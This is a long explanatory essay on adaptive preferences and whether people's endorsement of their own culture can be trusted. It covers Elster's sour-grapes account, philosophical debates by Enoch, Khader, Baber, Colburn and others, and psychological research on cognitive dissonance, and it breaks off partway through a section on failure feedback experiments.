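# Adaptive preferences and whether people's endorsement of their own culture can be trusted

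## Why people's approval of their own culture is taken as evidence, and why it is doubted

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because the option she favours is available and the alternatives are not. The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term in 1983, modelling it on the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Most of the later discussion concerns people who live in bad conditions and approve of them. If a group prefers its customs because its members had nothing else to choose, their approval may be weak evidence that the customs serve them well.

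Several philosophers discuss the same example. A woman grows up in a strongly patriarchal community, perhaps in South Asia, where wives commonly go short of food so that their husbands and sons can eat more. Her household has plenty for everyone, but she eats less than she would like and less than she needs, and becomes malnourished, while the men eat well beyond their needs. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, stresses that although gender norms play a part, the woman herself prefers this division of the food. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, adds that her society imposes heavy penalties on women who refuse, that her preference grew out of this pressure, and that she now values the sacrifice and will defend it.

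The example describes a type of case rather than a particular woman. Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development, reported cases of this kind in a 2011 book. Natalie Stoljar discussed them in 2014, and Enoch took the example from Stoljar. The philosophers' version is also simpler than the cases behind it. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader denies that such women have generally stopped wanting what is good for them. In her view, they fail to want it in some matters and may resist in others.

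It makes sense to begin with the woman's own judgment because she lives under the custom and knows what she loses by it and what she gains, which may include the respect of her neighbours and a sense of having done right by her family. A visitor sees little more than the small plate. Khader warns outsiders against "confusing difference with deprivation", a typical error in which they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well.

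Enoch thinks that everyone should start from two convictions about cases like this: consent matters a great deal, and consent is suspect. Consent can make the difference between a theft and a gift. But a man who hands his wallet to an armed robber, even eagerly, does not make the wallet the robber's property, and people who agree to the conditions of their own oppression do not thereby make those conditions acceptable. Sometimes their agreement is a sign of how deep the oppression goes. Enoch accuses John Stuart Mill of forgetting this second conviction. In 1859 Mill condemned Mormon polygamy in strong terms, yet held that the state could not forcibly intervene, because the women had entered their marriages voluntarily. Enoch does not claim that Mill reached the wrong conclusion about the state. His complaint is that Mill treated the women's agreement as the end of the matter and did not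 ask how they had come to give it. (He allows that a kinder reading is possible, on which Mill's point was that a woman in that community might really do best by becoming one of several wives.)

### Preferences, options and culture

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, distinguishes it from a desire, which is for a single thing. On Baber's account, a preference is a disposition to choose and need not come with any feeling. A dieter who has stopped craving cheese still prefers it to tofu if she would eat it instead whenever it did not make her gain weight. People can therefore have preferences they never act on, and can even be mistaken about what they prefer.

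The feasible set consists of the options that a person can get, or believes she can get. People also have preferences about options outside it. The woman in the example may have a view about eating her fill without anyone thinking less of her, although her community doesn't offer that option. Whether her preference is adaptive depends on that view. If she only ranks a small plate with a good name above a full plate with disgrace, she has weighed the consequences, and her ranking doesn't show that she has come to want less food. Her preference has adapted only if she would still choose the small plate when the full one carried no penalty. Pettigrew draws the same distinction with the case of a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. If he prefers a relationship with a woman plus his place in the community to a relationship with a man plus expulsion, he has compared two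 bundles. His preference is adaptive if he comes to prefer the relationship with a woman whether or not he would keep his place in the community.

Culture here means the practices, roles and standards of good conduct that members of a group learn from one another and expect one another to observe. The standards matter as much as the practices. A child in the woman's community learns both that wives eat little and that a wife who eats little is a good wife.

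### Going along, saying so, and approving on reflection

Endorsement is a person's approval of a practice or of a whole culture. The word covers three things that can come apart.

Compliance with a custom is the easiest kind of endorsement to observe and the hardest to interpret, because, as the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, choices reveal only how a person ranks the options she has, not how she would rank others. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes an Indian woman called Vasanti who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. An observer who knew only that she stayed would have concluded that she accepted the marriage, but she seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, and also part of a woman's lot.

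Stated approval provides further evidence, since a person can use words to compare her life with lives she cannot have. But what she says also depends on who is listening. A wife who answers a stranger's questions within earshot of her mother-in-law has reasons to praise a custom that are unrelated to its merits.

Reflective endorsement is approval that a person still gives after carefully examining what she wants and why. The woman in the example may also approve of the custom in this way, after thinking through what she loses by following it, recognising that other families divide their food differently, and concluding that her way is better. Writers usually give this kind of approval the most weight because it is harder to explain by habit or fear. It is a separate question whether it deserves that weight when the same upbringing formed both her attachment to the custom and her ways of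 reflecting.

A single word such as "preference" doesn't capture some of these differences. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) proposes replacing it with four terms, namely beliefs, choices, desires and values. In the woman's case, these might be the belief that men need much more food, the choice to serve herself last, a desire for no more than she takes, and the value she places on sacrifice. New information could correct the belief, but the value is harder to address because people's values are central to their sense of who they are, and the article warns that attempts to change them can cause lasting distress. Enoch similarly argues that the woman may be acting on a principle when she supports her community's practices, and that calling this a preference, as if it were a taste in food, misdescribes her.

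### What people use preferences for

Pettigrew distinguishes three roles that preferences play in ethics and politics. They help measure how well someone's life is going, they enter into collective decisions, and they protect a person's choices from interference. A preference that exists because alternatives were missing creates a different problem in each role.

On some theories, a person's life goes better the more her preferences are satisfied. These theories spare the theorist from deciding what is good for other people, but they imply that the woman is better off with small meals than with a fair share of the food, because she prefers them. The economist Amartya Sen's general objection, which Ingrid Robeyns reports in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, is that a person who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still score high on desire-fulfilment if he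 has learned to have "realistic" desires. The score rises both when people get more of what they want and when they learn to want less, so we can't tell from a high score which has happened.

Baber replies that this objection confuses preference with desire. Her main case is Jayamma, a woman whom Nussbaum describes, who hauls bricks at a kiln for starvation wages and does not spend energy being angry about it. Baber takes Jayamma to prefer a better job without frustration first, her present job without frustration second, and her present job with frustration last. Since the better job is out of reach, Jayamma does as well as she can by not minding. But her highest preference remains unsatisfied, so a theory based on her whole ranking will count her as badly off. If this is right, the measure still works in many cases that seem to defeat it. The weak point is the evidence for the ranking,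 because Baber calls Nussbaum's account of Jayamma's thoughts highly speculative, yet she also infers from Jayamma's circumstances what Jayamma would choose. The reply also does not help with a woman who would turn down the larger share even if she could have it for nothing. Baber accepts that authentic cases of adaptive preference exist but holds that they are less common than many writers suggest.

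Enoch doubts that a preference's history can matter much to theories that base value on preferences. If a preference is like an itch, it gives a reason to scratch regardless of its cause. If it is more like a judgment about what is worth having, its origins do matter, but then the theorist has already admitted that some things are worth having whether or not anyone prefers them. Enoch instead appeals to the common view that a life is better for being shaped by one's own choices. When a woman goes hungry yet again because of a preference that injustice produced in her, he says, her choice adds none of that value to her life.

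Adaptive preferences also pose a problem for social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Suppose the woman's community voted on how families should divide their food. If the wives have come to prefer the present custom, they will vote for it, and the result will look like freely given support. Robeyns raises this problem for the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Some of its supporters want the people concerned to draw up the list of abilities that count. A group that has learned from childhood to expect little may leave out abilities its members think they can't achieve, even if a change in social arrangements would make them achievable.

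Pettigrew asks whether such preferences should be counted at all, and leaves the question open. If the community counts the wives' votes, their past lack of options becomes a democratic reason not to give them options in the future. But if it discards those votes, the people who already get the least food also lose their say in how to divide it.

People normally think it wrong to stop an adult from doing what she has chosen when she wrongs nobody. Enoch traces this protection from interference to the value of autonomy, which he divides into sovereignty, having the last word on a matter that concerns oneself, and non-alienation, living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. A neighbour who forces the woman to eat more violates her sovereignty, however she came by her preference. But Enoch argues that if injustice shaped the preference, the neighbour does not violate non-alienation,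 because the commitment he overrides is in an important sense not hers. This is Enoch's test for when a preference loses this protection, and other writers have proposed different ones.

Even on Enoch's view, the loss only removes one barrier to interference and does not supply a reason to interfere. Other barriers can remain, such as the likelihood that intervention will fail or do harm, and the difficulty of knowing from outside how someone acquired a preference.

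### The difficulty

People learn most of the standards they judge their culture by from the same parents, teachers and neighbours who taught them its practices. When the woman asks herself whether it is right to eat last and get the least food, she consults her idea of what a wife owes her family, which she learned along with the custom. Her approval may be sincere and well considered and still reflect how she was raised more than what the custom does for her. The same holds for the visitor who is appalled by the custom, since he also learned from other people what a fair meal looks like.

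This cannot be enough to dismiss what either of them thinks. Enoch observes that presumably nobody's preferences are wholly self-created, and yet some preferences are autonomous. Pettigrew points out that even the most privileged people face limited options and often come to value what they can have. If every preference formed in that way lost its protection from interference, hardly anyone's choices would be safe. Both discuss a teenager who would most like to be a composer, discovers that she has some talent for philosophy but not for composing, and in time comes to prefer philosophy. Her preference is adaptive, but few people would think that a reason to overrule her choice of career. Outside influence can also improve a person's judgment. For example, most people who think cruelty is wrong first heard so from someone else.

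So anyone who wants to discount the woman's approval must point to something about its origin, or about what she approves of, that does not apply equally to the teenager, the visitor and everyone else. Khader (2009) says in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* that it is unclear what separates adaptive preferences from preferences that deserve public respect.

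## Sour grapes: how an option out of reach comes to be unwanted

Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from others by the process that produces them, which he described in a 1982 essay and again in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. The book's chapter on the subject opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which a nearly starving fox sees ripe red grapes high on a trellis and would gladly eat them. He can't reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine then asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

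### How the ranking changes

The fox starts out ranking the grapes above going without them. He then becomes convinced that he cannot get them, and from that moment his ranking is a source of discomfort. LibreTexts describes the discomfort as cognitive dissonance, here the strain of wanting something that one knows to be out of reach. The strain disappears if the wish does. So the fox's ranking shifts, without any decision on his part and without his noticing, until going without the grapes stands above eating them. With the sign ≻ for "ranks above", the change looks like this:

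- Ranking before: eat the grapes ≻ go without
- What he believes he can get: go without
- Ranking after: go without ≻ eat the grapes

The fox ends up with exactly what he now prefers. His preference changes because he believes he can't reach the grapes, and it would change in the same way if he were wrong about the height of the trellis. Elster adds that adaptation tends to overshoot. The fox would have been comfortable enough if he had merely stopped caring about grapes, but he comes to despise them.

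Nobody can watch a preference form, so Elster looked for evidence of the process in people's rankings. He tentatively proposed that if a person has the ranking ≻₁ when one set of options is feasible and ≻₂ when another set is, there should be no two options x and y such that x ≻₁ y and y ≻₂ x. Someone who adjusts sensibly to new circumstances may stop caring about differences among options she can no longer get and start caring about differences among options that have come within reach, but she has no reason to reverse any part of her old ranking.

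Elster illustrates a breach of the condition with an invented prisoner. As a free man he would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once he is inside, he changes his mind about more than that:

- Ranking before: free civilian ≻ prisoner ≻ guard
- What he can get: prisoner or guard
- Ranking after: guard ≻ free civilian ≻ prisoner

If the camp had only made him indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, while he still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with a truly Stoic self-mastery. But indifference is at best indirect evidence of self-mastery, because a person can slide into it without noticing. Logicians have also built formal theories of preference change, but according to *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, the theories proposed up to then did not provide a firm understanding of adaptive preferences.

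### Other ways in which wants change

Elster used "adaptive preferences" only for changes in desire that happen without a person's awareness. He contrasted them with character planning, in which a person deliberately works on her own desires to want what she can have. Stoics and Buddhists recommend this. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom Elster quotes, thought that the fox's verdict on the grapes would have been good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through his desire, but the fox reached it by deceiving himself.

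Elster thought that adaptation typically lowers a person's opinion of what she cannot get, while planning tends to raise her opinion of what she can. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a fox values grapes at 10 and berries at 4 but can reach only the berries. If he adapts, the value he places on grapes might fall to 2, and he will eat his berries, still worth 4 to him, without regret. If he instead cultivates a taste for berries, their value might rise to 9. He still slightly prefers grapes, but he is much better off. Elster welcomed this remaining preference for grapes because he agreed with Leibniz that some restlessness is essential to happiness. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, objects that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, which makes it hard to express the difference between raising the value of berries and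 lowering the value of grapes.

Planning and adaptation can also work together. Elster discusses a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. If the soldier hopes that combat will make him braver, his deliberate plan relies on a change in himself that he won't notice.

Learning by experience also changes rankings, and from outside it can look like habit. Mongin borrows Elster's case of a farmer who has worked in the city and returns to the land feeling nostalgic. The farmer may know better than most people what each life is like, or he may simply be unable to break the habits of the old one. Elster treats learning and habit as irreversible, but adaptation can reverse because people can adjust again when their options change. His example is a labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer the mechanised kinds of farming he used to rank last, although city life need not have taught him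 anything about farming.

Changing one's mind on new evidence is also different from adapting a preference. If a reliable neighbour tastes the grapes and reports that they are sour, the fox does well to stop wanting them. In the fable he also believes that they are sour, but Enoch argues that his preference is still adaptive, and not merely based on a false belief, because of how he came to believe it. Being unable to reach the grapes gives him no evidence about their taste and, at most, a reason to hope that they are sour, so his belief is a form of wishful thinking. Enoch contrasts the fox with a badly paid Walmart employee who votes on the belief that anyone in his country can rise, though nobody in his family has ever gone to college. This belief is false, but Enoch is unsure whether it formed in the same way as the fox's.

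Other people can remove a want on purpose. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected to defining freedom as the ability to do whatever one wants, because a ruler could then make his subjects freer by conditioning them to want less. Elster agrees that this would be manipulation, and that satisfying the remaining wants would not amount to freedom. He adds that satisfying people's wants is not freedom either when their aspirations have shrunk to fit their possibilities without any manipulation. But he thinks a person who consciously shapes herself to want only what she can get may be free in the Stoic sense.

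The malnourished woman of the previous section doesn't fit easily into this scheme. The fox wanted the grapes before giving them up, whereas the woman may never have wanted an equal share. Her neighbours' disapproval also influenced her preference as much as any discomfort at wanting what she couldn't have. Enoch says it isn't clear whether Elster's original notion applies to cases of oppression, although these have since become the central examples in the literature.

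People sometimes want a thing more because it is out of reach, as children often want what their parents forbid. Elster calls such wants counteradaptive and cites the saying that the grass is always greener on the other side of the fence. His examples also include a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London and in London when he is in Paris. Mongin points out that this man's options never change, since he can always travel between the cities, so his wants depend on where he is and not on what he can get.

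Counteradaptive wants can ruin a person. In a case Elster borrows from the economist von Weizsäcker, someone obsessed with novelty is destroyed by a series of changes, each of which he accepts as an improvement by the standards he acquired in the step before. But curing him is an easy decision, because it makes him both freer and better off. Curing someone of an adaptive preference may make her freer but less happy, which is why Elster thought adaptive preferences were the harder problem for ethics.

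### Why Elster thought it a problem for utilitarianism

In utilitarian theories, the best arrangement is the one that best satisfies people's wants. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should settle what is just if the process that narrows their choices also shapes what they want. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, because the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he will never have them, and his opinion can hardly justify the arrangement that produced it.

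Elster's main illustration is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He compares a pre-industrial society (x), the industrial society that replaced it (y), and a possible society that spreads the benefits of industry more widely (z). In his story the villagers are content with x and would not choose either of the others. Industry then improves their material position, and they come to want a good deal more than it gives them. The following numbers are invented, but they have the order that Elster assumes:

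| | Pre-industrial life (x) | Industrial life as it was (y) | Industrial life with wider benefits (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value by pre-industrial wants | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Value by industrial wants | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in society x, which they think the best of the three, and their satisfaction is 10. Afterwards they live in y with a satisfaction of 6, frustrated because they want z, though they would hate to go back to x. A utilitarian who works only with rankings can't say whether x or y is better, because people preferred x before industrialisation and prefer y after it. A utilitarian who can measure and add up satisfaction must say that industrialisation was a mistake, because satisfaction fell from 10 to 6.

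Elster finds this verdict unacceptable. He doesn't believe that the smallest loss of welfare must always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. He thinks the villagers were content because their wants had shrunk to fit their lives, and he agrees with Engels that this existence, however cosy, was not worthy of human beings. Nobody would want to solve social problems by handing out huge doses of tranquillisers, and Elster thinks it is no better if people tranquillise themselves. He believes some frustration may be good in itself, but he does not base his argument on this. He also doesn't claim that pursuing more and more goods is the best way to live. He says this pursuit becomes an addiction at some point, but denies that the early stages of industrialisation had reached that point.

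The utilitarian could refuse to count frustration that comes from unreasonable expectations rather than greater ambitions. Elster seems willing to allow this, but the factory workers in his example suffer from greater ambitions, and the utilitarian has no similar reason to ignore that. Baber's reply to Sen doesn't help either. It uses a person's whole preference ranking to show what she is missing, but the villagers' whole ranking puts the village first.

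Mongin's criticism is more damaging. The first row of the table requires pre-industrial villagers to have views about factories and wages that they have never seen and perhaps could not imagine. Mongin finds this assumption puzzling, since it gives them a premonition of the society to come. A plain utilitarian needs only to compare how content the villagers were with village life and how content the workers are with industrial life. Mongin also observes that the example breaks Elster's own condition, because people rank x above y before the change and y above x after it.

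Elster bases his diagnosis on another sign of autonomy, the workers' desire for something they cannot have. This is good evidence that they have not adapted their wants to factory life. But they also cannot return to the village, so their new dislike of village life could be sour grapes.

### The would-be composer

Elster's mechanism requires a change in how a person ranks the options, but people can mistakenly see a change where there is none. In Enoch's example, a musical teenager ranks composing first, philosophy second and law third. When she learns that she lacks the talent to compose, she chooses philosophy. Many writers would call her preference for philosophy adaptive, but she preferred it to law all along. Her preference becomes adaptive in an interesting sense only if she comes to rank philosophy above composing, so that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

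| After she gives up composing | Her ranking now | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the best career left | composer ≻ philosopher ≻ lawyer | No |
| She comes to prefer philosophy, having learned nothing new about either career | philosopher ≻ composer ≻ lawyer | Yes |
| She learns that composing would cost her most of her friendships, and decides against it | composer with friends ≻ philosopher ≻ composer without friends | No |

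The last row shows a choice between bundles, like the gay man's in the previous section. A fox who could get the grapes only by an exhausting and dangerous climb may leave them alone and still want them. Enoch therefore counts a preference as adaptive only if information about what is feasible has changed how someone ranks the same options, and not by making one of them more burdensome.

Contentment is not enough to show that a preference has adapted either. Enoch mentions a claim by the philosopher Peter Railton that people with a permanent colostomy report higher well-being than they had expected, and higher than people whose colostomy is temporary. Yet they would still prefer to live without one, so they have grown used to their condition without changing their preference.

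All the teenagers in the table become philosophers, so an observer who sees only their careers cannot tell them apart. The same is true of people who follow a custom. Enoch returns to the Mormon woman who agrees to become a man's third wife. If she prefers this to staying single in her community, she may have chosen the best of poor options, which is not adaptive. She may also prefer it to leaving, because she would lose too much by leaving. Or false beliefs may have persuaded her. Her preference starts to look adaptive only if she prefers this marriage to one in a more equal society, which she cannot have. Enoch concludes that clear cases are harder to find than people suppose and that almost any example will be open to dispute. He adds that the inquiry needed to settle the matter might be morally unacceptable.

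Elster offers a more practical test. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it or not, and knows she has that choice, then necessity can't be what shapes her want. Where she lacks that freedom, he relies on weaker evidence from her other wants. Someone who wants many things she can't have evidently doesn't make a habit of limiting her wants to what she can get, which gives some reason to trust her when she says she is happy with what she has. A woman who complains bitterly about her lack of land and schooling, but not about the size of her meals, would be more believable about her meals than a woman with no complaints at all. Both tests detect only adaptation, and Elster concedes that a want that passes could still come from some other disreputable mechanism.

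### Whether adaptive preferences are irrational

Several philosophers have tried to say exactly what the fox's mistake is. According to Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Luc Bovens held that in sour grapes a person changes her mind about a particular thing without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable. The fox turns against these grapes, but his view of what makes a good grape stays the same. A person who plans her character typically revises her reasons for ranking things as she does, and her new ranking follows from them.

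*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) draws on Bovens to argue that problematic adaptive preferences involve an error in reasoning, and gives the example of buying a car. Suppose you have a long commute and so care more about fuel consumption than about an elegant interior. You then find that the economical car is not for sale. This is a good reason to buy the elegant one, but it is no reason to think that fuel consumption now matters less than upholstery, because your commute is as long as before. A person with a problematic adaptive preference lets the unavailability of an option change what her reasons mean or how much they weigh, although it has no logical connection with either. The article presents this as an answer to Dale Dorsey, who argued in 2017 that what is wrong with the preferences people object to is always some fault other than adaptation.

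David Zimmerman objected that Bovens was wrong to look for the fault in the content of a person's reasons, because she can bring her general views into line with her disappointment. Zimmerman imagines a fox who persuades himself that all vermilion grapes are sour. This fox has perfectly consistent reasons for leaving the grapes alone, yet he is deceiving himself even more thoroughly than La Fontaine's fox. The car example suggests a reply, which is to ask whether anything except the height of the trellis prompted the fox's new opinion about vermilion grapes. But that question concerns the history of his reasons rather than their content.

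Enoch also finds adaptive preferences faulty because of the kind of reason that produces them. Normally a person has reason to want something because of what the thing is like. The teenager who turns against music does so because she'll be happier if she stops wanting to compose, which is a reason based on the effects of the desire rather than on music itself. Enoch compares her to someone who takes a large bribe to believe that the number of stars is even. The bribe is a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it is true, and the teenager's disappointment is likewise no evidence that composing is less worth wanting.

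Enoch acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether reasons of this sort are always of the wrong kind. His argument also assumes that things can be desirable whether or not anyone prefers them. If preferring a thing is what makes it desirable, the teenager has no separate fact about music to ignore. Enoch answers that even then, only a person's most basic preferences would create value, and the rest could still go wrong in the way he describes.

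Even if he is right, the fault may be small. Enoch stresses that a person who keeps chasing what she cannot get is plainly irrational, and that adapting is often a very good idea. The teenager may have a much better life if she stops comparing philosophy with music. For someone living under oppression, believing that she wants her best available option may be what allows her to survive. Her preference is then irrational in one respect but sensible in another, and nobody should blame her for it.

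Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, goes further and argues that many preferences others dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. People's tastes and goals respond to their past choices and circumstances, and we normally take the resulting preferences as giving them reasons to act. Bruckner thinks we should presume the same of preferences that respond to a lack of options, but that the person's own appraisal can defeat this presumption. The teenager has good reason to carry on with philosophy if she reflects on how she came to love it and still stands by it. But if she recognises her new opinion of music as a way of sparing her feelings, the presumption no longer holds for that preference.

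Bruckner resists the objection that someone who aims very low to avoid disappointment wastes her life, even if she approves of her own modesty. He thinks this judges her life by her talents rather than by anything she cares about. He accepts that his account needs a better description of reflection, because people can reflect on muddled preferences and still endorse them, yet requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. His account faces harder cases when a person's circumstances have shaped the standards she uses to reflect. The teenager can draw on years in which music mattered more to her than anything else, but the woman who eats last may have no earlier view of her own to compare with her present one.

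### Whether they are the person's own

The other charge against adaptive preferences is that they don't really belong to the person who has them. Elster made this charge but admitted that he could not define an autonomous want. He could only list the mechanisms that undermine autonomy and treat any want they didn't produce as autonomous. Colburn replies that this is circular, since one needs to know what autonomy is before one can say which mechanisms belong on the list.

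Colburn also argues that Elster never finds a sound basis for approving of character planning while condemning sour grapes. At one point Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. Elsewhere he calls it unconscious, but so are most of the processes that give people their wants, including hunger and tiredness, and nobody thinks that wanting to eat when hungry threatens autonomy. Elster also suggests that higher-order preferences guide character planning, while drives produce sour grapes. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has learned to want to be a woman without such disobedient wishes, and this higher-order preference suppresses her reluctance without her noticing. Her higher-order preference is in control, yet she seems less free than if she had argued about the dishes.

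Colburn's own criterion is covert influence, which occurs when a preference has an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. An influence can be unconscious without being covert in this sense. Someone who learns that she wants supper because her blood sugar is low will go on wanting supper. But the fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes are sour if he recognised that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. For Colburn, a person has not decided for herself on a preference that depends on this kind of ignorance. Character planning passes the test because the planner knows what she is doing and why.

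This criterion avoids Enoch's objection to treating all unconscious origins as suspicious, which is that all of our preferences may owe something to causes we don't know about. But Enoch would not accept that the fox's reasoning makes his preference any less his own, because people can have poor reasons for their preferences and still author their own lives. In Enoch's view, the teenager who has talked herself out of music may be open to criticism for it, but her life as a philosopher is as much her own work as anyone else's life is theirs.

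Colburn's test may also be too permissive. Zimmerman worried about people who respond to drastically reduced options by consciously getting rid of the desires that make them unhappy. A prisoner might train himself over many years to stop wanting to leave his cell. No covert influence shaped his preference, and on Elster's view it is hard to explain how he differs from a Stoic. Colburn can reply that the absence of covert influence is necessary but not sufficient for a person to decide for herself, and he leaves open what else she might need.

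The same gap appears with customs that people hand down openly. The woman who eats last may know that her mother taught her to do so, that her neighbours would shame her if she stopped, and that women elsewhere eat with their husbands, and still say that her way is right. If she keeps her preference knowing all this, it does not depend on the kind of covert influence Colburn describes, and he would need another reason to doubt it. Enoch, who asks whether injustice shaped the preference, would still regard it as not fully hers.

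## What studies show about wanting less when less is available

The fox's discomfort is a case of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger described in the 1950s as a tension that arises whenever people's thoughts conflict with one another or with their actions. Psychologists have run experiments on it ever since, but few of these put people in exactly the fox's position. In some, people give up one thing to get another. In others, they fail at something or hear that the authorities are about to ban something.

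### Liking what one has chosen

Jack Brehm ran the first free-choice experiment in 1956. In these experiments, participants rate or rank a set of goods, such as art prints or household appliances. They then choose between two they placed close together and rate the whole set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists call this widening gap "spreading", and for fifty years they took it as evidence that people come to think less of what they have given up.

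Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the gap will widen even if nobody's preferences change. They assume only that people's ratings and choices both roughly follow what they like, and that the ratings contain some error. Suppose that a woman likes print A at 6 and print B at 8, but hurries through the first round and rates both of them 7:

- First rating: A 7, B 7
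- What she really likes, throughout: A 6, B 8
- Her choice: B
- Second rating, on average: A 6, B 8
- Spreading: (8 − 7) − (6 − 7) = 2

Her choice is a clue that she liked B better all along, and the second rating corrects the first. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ran a computer simulation of the experiment in which participants' true preferences never changed. They still found spreading after difficult choices and hardly any after easy ones, the pattern researchers had treated as the mark of dissonance.

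Comparing the choosers with a control group that makes no choice doesn't remove the problem. About a quarter of choosers pick the item they had ranked lower, and researchers usually left these people out of the comparison. The control group includes people who would have done the same, but researchers can't identify and exclude them because they never choose.

Chen and Risen compared people who made the same choice at different times. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints, and each student chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before ranking the prints again, and half chose afterwards. When the second group ranked the prints again, they couldn't have been justifying their choice, because they had not yet made it and did not expect it. The second experiment, with 100 students, had the same structure, but each student made only one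 choice between the two rankings and knew they would receive the print they chose.

| Average spreading, in places on the ranking | Chose before ranking again | Chose after ranking again |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly, but when Chen and Risen analysed the same data in the traditional way, they found a significant effect that would have been taken as evidence of dissonance. In the second experiment, the early choosers showed about twice as much spreading as the late ones, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). So choosing may have changed some preferences, but about half of the early choosers' spreading had another source.

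Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although part of the result can be recovered. They also pointed out that spreading occurs in designs that should be free of the flaw Chen and Risen described. In one of these, the "blind choice" experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues described in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, participants only believed that they were choosing, so their supposed choices could not reveal what they already liked. They still came to prefer what they thought they had picked.

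Researchers have since corrected for the flaw. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that unpublished failures had inflated it. Izuma and Murayama had earlier found an average of 0.26. The corrected studies therefore support the effect Brehm reported, though it is modest.

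In the online experiment reported in *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), taking or rejecting a lottery made almost no difference to whether people chose it later. Participants first saw eight pairs of lotteries that paid real money. Each pair contained a target and a lottery that was plainly better or plainly worse, so chance decided whether they rejected the target or took it. They then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had taken the targets chose them again 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. This result doesn't contradict dissonance theory, because nobody regrets passing over a lottery that is worse in every way. But it suggests that choosing something is not enough to make people want it more,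 at least when they can see exactly what each option is worth.

Most of these experiments also concern things that people chose for themselves. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people rated holiday destinations and chose between similar ones. They thought more highly of the chosen places both immediately afterwards and three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves instead of following a computer's instructions. If this holds generally, it may help explain why someone grows fonder of a career or a husband she picked. It does much less to explain the preferences of the woman who eats last, because she never got to choose between equal meals.

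Comparisons between cultures have also used free-choice experiments, and several found less spreading among Japanese participants than among North Americans. Chen and Risen note that this might reflect how people rank and choose. Japanese participants will show less spreading, whether or not they feel less dissonance, if they rank the items more consistently or give less weight to their own tastes when they choose. But Japanese participants do show spreading when experimenters make them think of other people watching. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a plan to examine the question in a different kind of experiment, using data from 3,822 people in 18 countries.

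### Coming to believe what one has gone along with

The other classic dissonance experiment, induced compliance, is more like following a custom. Participants write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Some are led to feel they could refuse, while others are simply told to write it. According to dissonance theory, those who feel free should change their minds more, because they can't excuse the essay by saying they had no choice.

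Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led the largest test of this prediction, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. It included nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Participants who felt free to refuse to write against their own views did not change their attitudes significantly more than those who felt they had to. But people who wrote against their own views did change their attitudes more than people who wrote about a neutral subject.

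Vaidis concluded that the experiment doesn't provide robust evidence for dissonance. The remaining difference could still matter for the study of customs, since it suggests that people move towards a position when they have to argue for it, whether or not they feel responsible. A woman who must explain to her daughters every day why wives eat last might be persuaded by her own explanations. This process differs from the fox's because he wants something he can't have, while she may only be repeating an argument she has learned.

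### Failure and prohibition

A more direct test of the fable is to make a goal seem harder to reach. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarises six experiments with 1,304 participants by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent. Participants received feedback on a practice version of a cognitive test in five of the experiments, and on their academic performance in the other. The researchers gave good or poor feedback at random, so the two groups did not differ in ability. Sjåstad explained in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* that the team wanted to know whether failure makes success look more attractive, like the greener grass of the proverb, or less attractive, like the grapes.

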